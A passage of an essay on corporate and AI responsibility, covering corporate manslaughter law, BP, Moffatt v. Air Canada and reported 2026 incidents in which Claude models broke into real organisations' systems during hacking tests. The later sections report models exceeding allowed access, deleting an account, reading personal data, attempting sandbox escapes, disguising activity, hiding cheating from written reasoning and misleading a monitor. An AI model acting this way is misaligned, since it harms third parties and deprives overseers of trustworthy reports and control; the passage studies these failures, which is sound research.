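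The judge, Mr Justice Turner, had accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. The prosecution failed because of the identification doctrine, under which a company had a guilty mind only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had one, usually a director or very senior manager. In the leading case, the House of Lords had decided that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was too junior to count, so Tesco could defend itself by blaming him as if he were an outsider.

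Turner also refused to add together the faults of different people. If five managers had each been slightly careless, the prosecution could not present this as one serious failure by the company. List, however, thinks a company can be seriously at fault in such a case even though none of its members is.

In practice, the doctrine worked only against very small companies. The first company convicted of manslaughter in England, in 1994, was a one-man business whose guilt followed automatically from its managing director's. Pettit thinks a group with a dictator has no mind of its own, which would mean that the companies easiest to convict had the weakest claim to be agents. The doctrine also gave large companies a reason to spread responsibility for safety as thinly as possible. In the two years after the ferry sank, 31 people died in a fire at King's Cross underground station, 167 on the Piper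 Alpha oil platform and 35 in a rail crash at Clapham. Inquiries severely criticised the operators each time, but no manslaughter conviction followed.

After another rail crash, at Southall, senior judges decided that a "non-human defendant" could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence without evidence that an identified human being was guilty of it too, according to the trade magazine Personnel Today. They said that any change was a matter for Parliament.

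### The 2007 corporate manslaughter law

CMS Law-Now's *Corporate Manslaughter Bill consultation* (2005) says the main effect of the government's draft bill was that prosecutors would no longer need to find a "controlling mind" who had personally been grossly negligent. Parliament eventually made this change in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force on 6 April 2008, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal law in healthcare*. Under the Act, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what people could reasonably expect of it. Senior managers' role in organising those activities must be a substantial part of the failure, but none of them has to be guilty of a crime.

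This is much closer to what philosophers mean by corporate responsibility. A jury could consider the electricity company's lapsed medical check directly, instead of looking for one grossly careless director. It would hardly matter whether clerks or an AI agent had sent the crew to the man on the ventilator, because the jury would be judging how senior managers had organised disconnections.

However, prosecutors have rarely used the Act. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, with 29 convictions and 11 acquittals. There were none in 2018 or 2019. Campaigners had expected around 45 a year, according to *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024), an article by a safety activist who had campaigned for a stronger law. Holder adds that nearly three people a week were still dying at work. The safety charity RoSPA reports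 that research by the Scottish Trades Union Congress found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland since 2008.

Holder complains that prosecutors have pursued only "business minnows". The eleventh conviction is typical. According to the Open University's *Corporate Killing With Impunity*, a court fined Pyranha Mouldings, a small kayak maker, £200,000 after a worker died trapped in an industrial oven. The bias towards small firms has therefore outlasted the identification doctrine. One likely reason is the requirement about senior managers, who are much easier to connect with a death in a workshop than with one at a distant branch of a large company. Cost may also matter, since these investigations usually take years and large companies can afford to contest them.

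Holder's main objection to the Act is that it punishes only the organisation. He thinks negligent directors should go to prison. Directors can still face ordinary manslaughter charges, and in 2022 a court sentenced the owner of a food waste company to 13 years after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. But she ran the site herself, and such cases are rare in large companies. Holder credits the threat of prison with part of the fall in deaths among British construction workers, from 151 in 1990 to 51 in the latest year he gives. He may be right, but the figures alone don't show how much of the fall came from that threat rather than from changes in equipment, training and the size of the industry.

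Parliament has also relaxed the identification doctrine for other crimes. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of an economic crime if one of its senior managers committed it. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this rule to all offences. The extension took effect across the United Kingdom on 29 June 2026, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), and applies to managers acting within their actual or apparent authority.

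The new rule makes it easier to convict large companies, but it still depends on a human offender. If a company's AI agent broke into a competitor's computers to win a contract, without any senior manager knowing or intending it, there might be no manager's crime to attribute to the company. The 2007 Act is a better model for such cases because it concerns how a company organises its work. But its record suggests that a well-designed offence is not enough if prosecutors seldom bring charges.

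### Deepwater Horizon

US federal law is more favourable to prosecutors. A company is generally criminally liable for crimes that its employees, senior or not, commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP Exploration and Production pleaded guilty in January 2013 to 14 criminal counts, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Eleven of the counts were for the deaths. The Justice Department calls these "felony manslaughter", while Hart Energy's *BP Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* describes them more technically as misconduct or neglect of ships' officers. The other three were for obstructing Congress and breaking two environmental laws.

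BP admitted that its two highest-ranking supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs that oil and gas were flowing into the well and had not taken obvious steps to prevent a blowout. It also admitted that a senior executive had misled Congress about the size of the spill. BP publicly estimated that the well was leaking 5,000 barrels a day, but government and independent scientists later concluded that it had leaked more than 60,000 a day.

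BP's criminal penalties came to $4 billion, the largest criminal settlement in US history at the time. About $2.4 billion of this was for restoring the Gulf's environment and $350 million for preventing and responding to future spills. BP separately agreed to pay $525 million to settle claims by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The judge put the company on probation for five years, the longest term the law allows, and required it to accept a safety monitor, an ethics monitor, and an independent auditor.

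The BP case shows that a court can punish a very large company severely. It is weaker evidence that a company can be at fault when no individual is, because BP's admissions blamed the deaths on two particular employees. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against both men in 2015, so BP was convicted over the deaths but no court had found either man guilty of manslaughter.

BP may also have learned little from being punished. Holder points out that it had already paid $373 million for the explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and for other failings. In 2022, two workers died in a fire at a BP refinery in Toledo. BP told the federal safety board investigating the fire that it knew of no assessment of the refinery's safety culture since an independent review in 2007. A company that large will have some accidents however careful it is, so three disasters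 don't prove that fines are useless. But fifteen years without a known follow-up to a safety review is the kind of failure that earlier punishment should have corrected.

### Fines that miss the people who could have prevented the harm

When a court fines a company, the money comes mainly from its shareholders, and perhaps indirectly from its staff and customers. Few of these people could have prevented the harm. If the harm resulted from cuts to maintenance, for example, the executive who made them may have left years earlier with a bonus.

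The political theorist David Ciepley argues that this problem is built into the way companies work. As Mansell and colleagues summarise his argument, the law grants companies valuable privileges. For example, limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, and entity shielding prevents a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets. Companies should provide public benefits in return, but their charters no longer ensure that they do. Ciepley thinks fines are often ineffective and may be unjust, whether courts impose them on the company, individuals, or both. He adds that trying to punish the company as a group agent does not seem to help either.

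He still considers punishment necessary, but wants to reduce the temptation to misbehave by changing who controls companies. He favours the Danish industrial foundation, which owns a business, takes a long-term view, and gives part of its dividends to charity.

BP's sentence included a modest version of this idea, since the monitors and probation conditions affected how people ran the company, not just how much money it had. Ownership by a foundation would last longer than five years of probation, but it would do little about harm that results from confusion. The electricity company's mix-up over its medical check could just as easily happen in a company whose profits go to charity. For such failures, a court order to restore the check and prove that it works would be more useful than a fine or a new owner.

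### Companies that change identity

By the time it went on trial, the company that owned the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had changed its name from Townsend Car Ferries to P&O European Ferries. This made no legal difference, because a company with a new name is still the same legal person. Mergers, sales and break-ups are harder cases, because a court should punish only the agent that committed the crime, and after a few such changes it may be unclear whether that agent still exists.

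Under Mihailis Diamantis's test, this depends only on whether the company still has the organisational shortcoming that led to the crime. The electricity company is an example of how the test might work.

| What happens after the man's death | Is the company still the same offender? |
|---|---|
| It changes its name but never restores the medical check | Yes |
| It merges with a competitor, and the merged company keeps the flawed procedure | Yes, the merged company is |
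| It restores the check and makes sure that one office is responsible for it | No |
| It splits into two companies, and both keep the flawed procedure | Both successors seem to be |

The test is most attractive when applied to the merger, because the company's buyer has a strong reason to look for defects and repair them.

Splitting the company creates a logical problem. If both successors are identical to the original company, they should be identical to each other, but they are two companies. Diamantis says his theory can remain neutral about the metaphysics of corporate personhood. He might therefore reply that the test tells a court who inherits criminal liability, and that two companies can inherit it just as two children can inherit a house.

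The case of the company that restores its check is more troubling. A man who robs a bank and then reforms is still the man who robbed it, and we may still think he deserves punishment. Diamantis believes his test serves retribution, rehabilitation and deterrence. It clearly serves rehabilitation, since it rewards companies for correcting their defects. It seems much less suited to retribution, and it could weaken deterrence if companies learned they could profit from a dangerous practice until somebody died and then escape conviction by ending it. Courts could reduce this problem by making reformed companies give up those profits and compensate the victims.

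This test may suit AI systems better than companies, because developers replace AI systems so often. Whatever the new version was called, investigators would test whether it still had the tendency that caused the harm. Retraining that removed the tendency would achieve what the public wanted, and nobody is likely to object that the chatbot had escaped the suffering it deserved.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

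Companies are now also held responsible for what their software tells people. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, after Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and then asked for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not reach an agreement.

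In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

Air Canada had argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Air Canada's argument went further than that in one way, since it would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

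Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) wrote in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the decision is important because it reaffirms a well-established principle of organisations' responsibility.

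The Air Canada case supports few other conclusions. It was a small claim, and the tribunal's reasoning does not bind other courts. Air Canada had an employee argue the case, did not produce the contract terms it relied on, and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answer against its own policy in a few minutes. A court would find it harder to decide a case in which a company had tested its system thoroughly and the system still made a mistake that nobody could have predicted.

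In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had been negligent and had designed the product defectively. OpenAI denied that it was liable. A court can judge how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT without first deciding whether ChatGPT is an agent.

### Vicarious liability

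Rivers held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness. If a human employee had carelessly misled Moffatt, the airline would ordinarily have been liable even if it had chosen, trained and supervised that employee well. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

A company can often be held liable for what its employees do even if it forbade them to do it. In 1898, an English court convicted a grocery business because an assistant had sold American ham as Scotch ham, though written instructions forbade staff to describe ham by its place of origin. In the 1990s, the House of Lords found a concrete company in contempt of court because employees had made forbidden agreements with competitors, against management's express orders. One judge pointed out that a company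 could otherwise benefit from unlawful deals and escape liability by forbidding its staff to make them. The same reasoning applies to a company that instructs its AI agent to obey the law and then profits when the agent breaks it.

But vicarious liability normally requires an employee or other legal person who has committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person, so someone harmed by an AI system may need to prove that the company itself was careless. An airline passenger who loses money because of a careless clerk can recover it from the airline, but a passenger who loses the same amount because of a chatbot that the airline tested with great care perhaps cannot. This difference is hard to justify, since the airline chose to replace clerks with a chatbot and keeps any savings.

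The simplest remedy, suggested by List's referee, is to treat an AI system's unreasonable conduct as if it were an employee's. Legislators could do this without giving the system legal status of its own.

### AI systems as part of the company

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson offer a philosophical version of the tribunal's view that a chatbot is part of a website. They compare AI systems to the structure of a bureaucracy, meaning its hierarchy, forms and procedures. A procedure can shape thousands of decisions without anyone blaming the procedure itself. Schmitz and Bryson reject the choice between treating AI systems as mere tools and treating them as beings with moral status.

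Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement that lets responsibility drain away an "ethics sink". They argue that people create ethics sinks through decisions about how to design the technology and the organisation, and that AI does not create them by itself. Their framework for public bodies requires clear and just lines of human accountability, and the people who work with the system must be able to verify that it functions correctly. The organisation should also introduce AI only where doing so does not weaken its legitimacy or long-term stewardship. Schmitz and Bryson want people to regard any design that allows an ethics sink as plainly negligent.

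On this view, many apparent responsibility gaps are cases of ordinary carelessness. If an electricity company lets an AI agent order disconnections and assigns nobody to check them, it has made a bad decision about how to organise itself, and we can blame it for that. If List and Pettit are right about companies, the company is already a responsible agent, so we don't need the software to be one too.

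Suppose instead that nobody was careless. The company assigned staff to check the orders, but the agent still cut off a man whose file contained the word "ventilator". On this view the company disconnected him, but it may not deserve blame, because blame also requires knowledge. If a clerk had read the file, most people would say that the company knew about the ventilator. This is less clear when only the agent has processed the file, but there is a good reason to say that the company knew, since it chose to have the agent do the clerk's reading. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowledge, and therefore blame, by having software read everything its customers sent.

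Schmitz and Bryson's view is also hard to apply to work that crosses company boundaries. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports an example from Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which an AI agent distributes a task among thousands of specialised subagents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct who decided what. If one company runs all the subagents, this need not matter, because everything they do counts as the company's act. If the subagents belong to a dozen companies, each company can say that the mistake happened somewhere else, much as the electricity company's two offices did. Contracts could settle in advance which company pays, but they would not show which one was at fault.

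### AI systems with no company behind them

If an AI system is responsible only as part of a company, it is unclear who should answer for a system that is not part of one. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, use medieval English law on animals to address this question. According to Farrar, they classify AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

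| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Most of these animals pose no new problem of principle. The owners of the Pomeranian and the pit bull both pay for the damage, and the pit bull's owner must also follow stricter rules. With foxes, somebody is often responsible but hard to find. If an anonymous user runs a modified model to defraud pensioners, there is no gap in responsibility, because the user is a criminal whom the police have not caught. A developer who released the model with extreme carelessness may also be liable.

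Treating an AI agent as part of a company doesn't help when the company no longer exists. Suppose a small company builds an agent to trade online and pay for its own computing. The company goes bankrupt, its founder dies, and the agent keeps trading for three years, then empties several people's bank accounts. Nobody is using the agent, and no company benefits from what it does. We can still ask whether the founder should have made sure it would stop, but he may have had no reason to expect it to survive or to steal.

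Under English law until 1846, an object or animal that killed someone when no human was at fault could become a "deodand", which the Crown confiscated, in theory for pious uses. Nobody had to decide whether the object or animal was a moral agent. A modern version could let a court shut down an ownerless AI system and seize any money it controlled to pay its victims. If the money ran out, a fund that developers had paid into could cover the rest.

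That would deal with compensation and safety, but it would leave open whether the agent was to blame. The victims might feel that a thief had robbed them, and they would be right if the agent understood that stealing was wrong and did it anyway. The corporate model cannot settle whether it was to blame, because the model explains how a company can be responsible for an AI system's acts, and there is no company in this case.

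## What observed AI conduct shows

Philosophers have mostly discussed imaginary machines when asking whether an AI system could have the moral judgment, knowledge and control that blame requires. There is now better evidence, because in 2026 several AI systems broke into real organisations' computers without anyone intending it, and one developer ran experiments to find out why.

### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

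*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the model was doing an exercise, built by an outside partner, in which it had to hack a fictional target to find a secret piece of information. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

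| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository and got into a security firm's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
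| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | A real company that was taking part in the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise, which the model tried eight times to abandon |

Anthropic had disclosed three of these cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and had treated them mainly as operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic believed them. By September it regretted this and attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It found no sign that the models had goals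 beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

That last finding doesn't apply to the test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 created fake identities and disguised its earlier activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers deliberately gave the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened.

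Anthropic's most useful method was to cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, change something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. No court can do this with a human defendant or a company. But the model may behave badly in these continuations only because the record already contains bad behaviour, and Anthropic relied on other AI models to classify most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It has asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports how much access METR received.

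### Moral judgment

The models could state moral norms. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software in the real repository would be an unacceptable attack on real people's systems. It then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and went ahead. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

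To find out whether a stated norm guides what a model does, Anthropic interrupted the internal research model and asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 cases, the answer was no. The model carried on with the task anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it was about to do. This falls short of hypocrisy, since a man who would never shoot a person may fire at what he takes to be a dummy. But the norm protects nobody if the model always concludes that the target is simulated.

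The models' norms also seem to have been much less stable than their goals. All of them pursued the assigned task for hours. But when Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that the task did not name, the model stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the message, 55% of the time if it had taken one more turn since, and only 40% after three turns. This test measures obedience as much as moral judgment, but the rapid decline suggests that the model was not firmly committed to the norm.

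A model's restraint also varied by setting. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its limits, and a set of ordinary programming tasks that it could finish only by trying to escape its sandbox (the closed environment it was working in). The table gives the percentage of hacking runs in which each model did something severely harmful and the percentage of programming runs in which it tried to escape.

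| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models quite differently, which we wouldn't expect if each model had a single, stable respect for limits. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to escape, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Both sets of figures probably exaggerate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the testing software was designed to provoke them. In the hacking exercise, the newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Newer models also seem to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models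 from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Human honesty varies with the situation too, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a model lacks moral judgment. The best evidence that a model has moral judgment comes from Opus 4.7. In unaltered reruns of its incident, it acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), which makes sense because the model already believed the company was real. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model responded to whether it had permission, which is morally relevant. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

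That is close to what Pettit means by being open to challenge by reasons. Mythos 5 did much worse. When it admitted that its actions might cause real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Even Opus 4.7 did only part of what we would expect from a moral agent, since a person who accepts a criticism can also apply it later. It accepted the criticism in a rerun that ended soon afterwards, and no other copy of the model learned from it.

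### Knowledge

An agent can meet List's knowledge condition without knowing the relevant facts, as long as it had reasonable access to them. To see whether Mythos 5 had such access, Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately. These copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so in its written reasoning for only three items, about 1%. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. For the internal research model, the equivalent figures were 66% and 31%.

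This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the copies judged each item without having read that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have some reason to discount one or even several realistic details. But what Mythos 5 said about its situation changed in a way that its instructions can't explain. Around the time it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. By the time it published the software, it had seen far more evidence but hardly ever acknowledged such effects. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm if Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%).

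Ignorance would be a poor excuse for a person whose ignorance deepened as the evidence accumulated. Criminal courts in many countries treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth much like people who know it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, so the model may not have avoided the truth deliberately. But it never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent.

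Opus 4.7 was ignorant in a different way. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model questioned this assumption in 1.5% of cases.

The models have one reasonable excuse, which is that developers train them largely in simulations. Anthropic thinks this may dispose them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A pilot who had only ever flown simulators might make a similar mistake in a real cockpit, and we would mostly blame whoever put the pilot there. But Anthropic also objects to the models' inference that they may do anything in a simulation, since a model that often can't tell whether it is in one should be careful either way.

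### Control

For List, an agent controls an action if its own beliefs and goals make the difference to whether it happens. Anthropic's reruns come close to testing this directly. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns regardless of the evidence, so its stated view apparently made no difference to what it did.

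When a line in the output stated more bluntly that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the software, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The internal research model always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement called the situation a simulation.

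So these models' beliefs can control their actions, but Mythos 5 seems to have needed certainty of harm before it would stop. A driver who knows a train is probably coming, but crosses the tracks because he isn't certain, is reckless, and we blame people for recklessness. If the models met the other conditions for responsibility, their recklessness would not excuse them either.

Chance is a more serious problem for the claim that the models had control. In the original incident, the internal research model recognised a real company's name and broke off its attack. Anthropic reran that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It is hard to give an agent much credit for a choice it would so rarely repeat. But some good human choices might look just as lucky if we could rerun them.

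It also matters whether the models could have given up. When Anthropic let the internal research model end the task without a penalty, the model always did so within a few turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but an error on Anthropic's side made the command fail. That only partly excuses the model, because it could have left other people's machines alone and waited for the session to end.

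### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Companies and people who answer a complaint with reasons are supposed to give the reasons they actually acted on, but AI models often don't. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic included hints about the answers in its questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

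Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure taught the model to mention its cheating less.

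A company can get the same result by disciplining staff who use the word "defect" in emails. Investigators can still interview the staff, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to examine its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. But such tools can produce fabricated statements, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive.

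Written reasoning can still help monitors detect misconduct. In OpenAI research that Naru News also describes, a monitoring system that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one type of cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. With Mythos 5, reading the reasoning had the opposite effect. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning but about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless.

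People also misreport their motives, and we still blame them, so giving one's real reasons can't be a strict condition for blame. Giving them matters more when a model explains itself or apologizes afterwards, because the explanation or apology is of little use if training has shaped what the model says about its conduct without changing the conduct.

### Dividing the blame for the incidents

List holds people responsible for what an AI system does only through enacting, authorising or designing roles. Nobody enacted these attacks, since no operator knew about them while they were happening. The authorising role was much larger. Anthropic ran the models for many hours without the safeguards it builds into its products, and it never specified which systems they could access. It also had not adequately checked that the environment was isolated, and the partner that built the environment had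 left the connection open.

As the designer, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting round the obstacle. Anthropic had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

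Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so not everyone took proper care. Suppose a human security tester had been told that the network was closed, had seen everything that Mythos 5 saw, and had carried on. We would blame the employer for the open connection and the tester for ignoring the signs, and neither fault would excuse the other. Mythos 5 was in the tester's position, so the tester's share of the blame might be left over after the human failures are counted.

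This share of the blame isn't large, because Mythos 5 did fairly little damage. Anthropic thinks that the 15 machines that installed its software all belonged to security firms that examine new software for threats. Anthropic is also a good candidate to bear the blame. If an AI system's acts are the acts of the company that uses it, as Schmitz and Bryson's view implies, then Anthropic itself ignored the signs. None of its employees seems to have done anything very bad. Choosing the more usable version of a model was reasonable on the evidence they had, and perhaps trusting the partner was too. Together, these decisions put a reckless system on the open internet with nobody watching. As with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the organisation looks more at fault than any one person in it. Anyone who accepts corporate responsibility can therefore account for nearly all the blame without assigning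 any to Mythos 5, but anyone who rejects it has to explain the blame that individual employees don't bear.

### Which thing acted

Someone who still wanted to blame the AI system would have to say which thing they mean. "Mythos 5" could mean the trained model, a large file of numbers that doesn't change during use. It could also mean the running copy that published the software, or all the copies together.

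The running copy is the best candidate for having acted, because it had the goal, read the evidence and took the steps. But its faults seem to belong to the trained model. Opus 4.7 ran the same exercise four times, and all four copies mistook the same real company for the fictional one. The copies had the same training, and training is what we suspect when four employees independently make the same mistake.

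It is even harder to say what the AI system knew. Most copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence in isolation recognised it as real, but the copy in the incident did not. It would be odd to hold that copy guilty because of what other copies recognised. Even a single copy may not have one point of view. When the record of a run becomes too long, the software summarises it and the model continues from the summary. After the second summary, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged real-world effects rose from almost zero to about 40%.

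The copy that acted was also gone within days, when its session timed out. Anthropic can retrain the model, but that changes only future copies, which have done nothing wrong. A human offender, by contrast, is usually still there to face the complaint.

It is usually clear who belongs to a corporate agent. Company law provides a register entry and a charter, and the company's own records show who worked for it and who decided what. A court can use these to tell that a dispatcher belongs to the electricity company and that the driver of a hired van doesn't. AI developers also have excellent records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and few companies could produce minutes as complete. But a transcript records only what one copy of a model read, wrote and did. It doesn't settle whether tomorrow's copy is the same agent, and AI systems have no charter that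 does.

Some philosophers think this disqualifies AI models as agents altogether. As Fourie explains, enactivists hold that a genuine agent sets its own boundary instead of having an observer draw it. Barandiaran and Almendros applied this and other tests in 2025 and concluded that current language models are not agents. The test may be too strict for anyone who believes in corporate agency, because the law draws much of a company's boundary. But a company's members still maintain that boundary by deciding whom to hire and what to buy, whereas a running copy of a model has no influence over which other copies count as part of the same agent.

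### Teams of AI agents

An organised team of AI agents would solve some of these problems. Suppose the electricity company sets up a permanent team in which one agent reads customers' messages, another checks payments, a third proposes disconnections and a fourth approves or rejects them. The team keeps shared files that survive when a copy shuts down, and its rules specify which output counts as the team's decision. This is roughly the decision structure that French requires of a company. The team's attitudes also supervene on its members' attitudes, as a company's do, whereas a single model's do not.

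Anthropic found that copies of Mythos 5 reached opposite conclusions depending on what else they had read. This suggests that a team of copies whose members read different files could disagree and face the discursive dilemma, as a board of directors can. If the copies always agreed, the team would have no view distinct from its members'.

Several copies working in the same place are not necessarily a team. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that other AI systems had probably created there, but Anthropic found no coordination between them. Philosophers generally require more than parallel behaviour for an action to be shared. In Fourie's summary, Michael Bratman requires interlocking plans and Margaret Gilbert a joint commitment.

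OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of parts of that attack, in which a model could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. None of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version deliberately trained in a way that encourages cheating did so in 38% of runs. Agents that follow such notes help each other, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they are not yet a group agent.

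A well-organised team might meet the knowledge condition better than any of its members. A reviewing agent that saw each piece of evidence separately would probably have recognised that the internet was real long before Mythos 5 published anything. Companies employ auditors for much the same reason. The reviewer would need to see the evidence without the acting agent's commentary, which easily misled Anthropic's monitor. It should probably also be a different model, because copies of one model can miss the same thing, as the four copies of Opus 4.7 did.

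Organisation could also make a team's moral conduct more reliable. Mythos 5 usually followed a limit it had just read but often stopped following it three steps later, so an agent that repeated the limit before every action might prevent a good deal of harm. Hospitals similarly use checklists to keep care consistent when staff are tired. There is little evidence yet on how well this works for AI systems. Google DeepMind and its partners announced a $10 million fund for research on the safety of multi-agent systems only in June 2026, and in September Anthropic was still adapting its tests to cover groups of agents.

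This kind of team of AI agents is more like a company than a single model is, but it can't get its moral judgment the way a company does. A hospital checklist works because the nurse who reads it already understands why the patient matters and will object if the list is wrong. The team has nothing like that nurse unless at least one agent can recognize for itself when an order is wrong.

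## Legal and economic analysis of AI systems as corporate-style persons

Someone who thinks no AI system can recognise that an order is wrong might still support giving some of them the legal status of a company, if that would get injured people compensated or make dangerous systems easier to stop. That status is unlikely to do either once anyone can set up a company, and find an AI system to run it, for almost nothing.

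### What incorporation does

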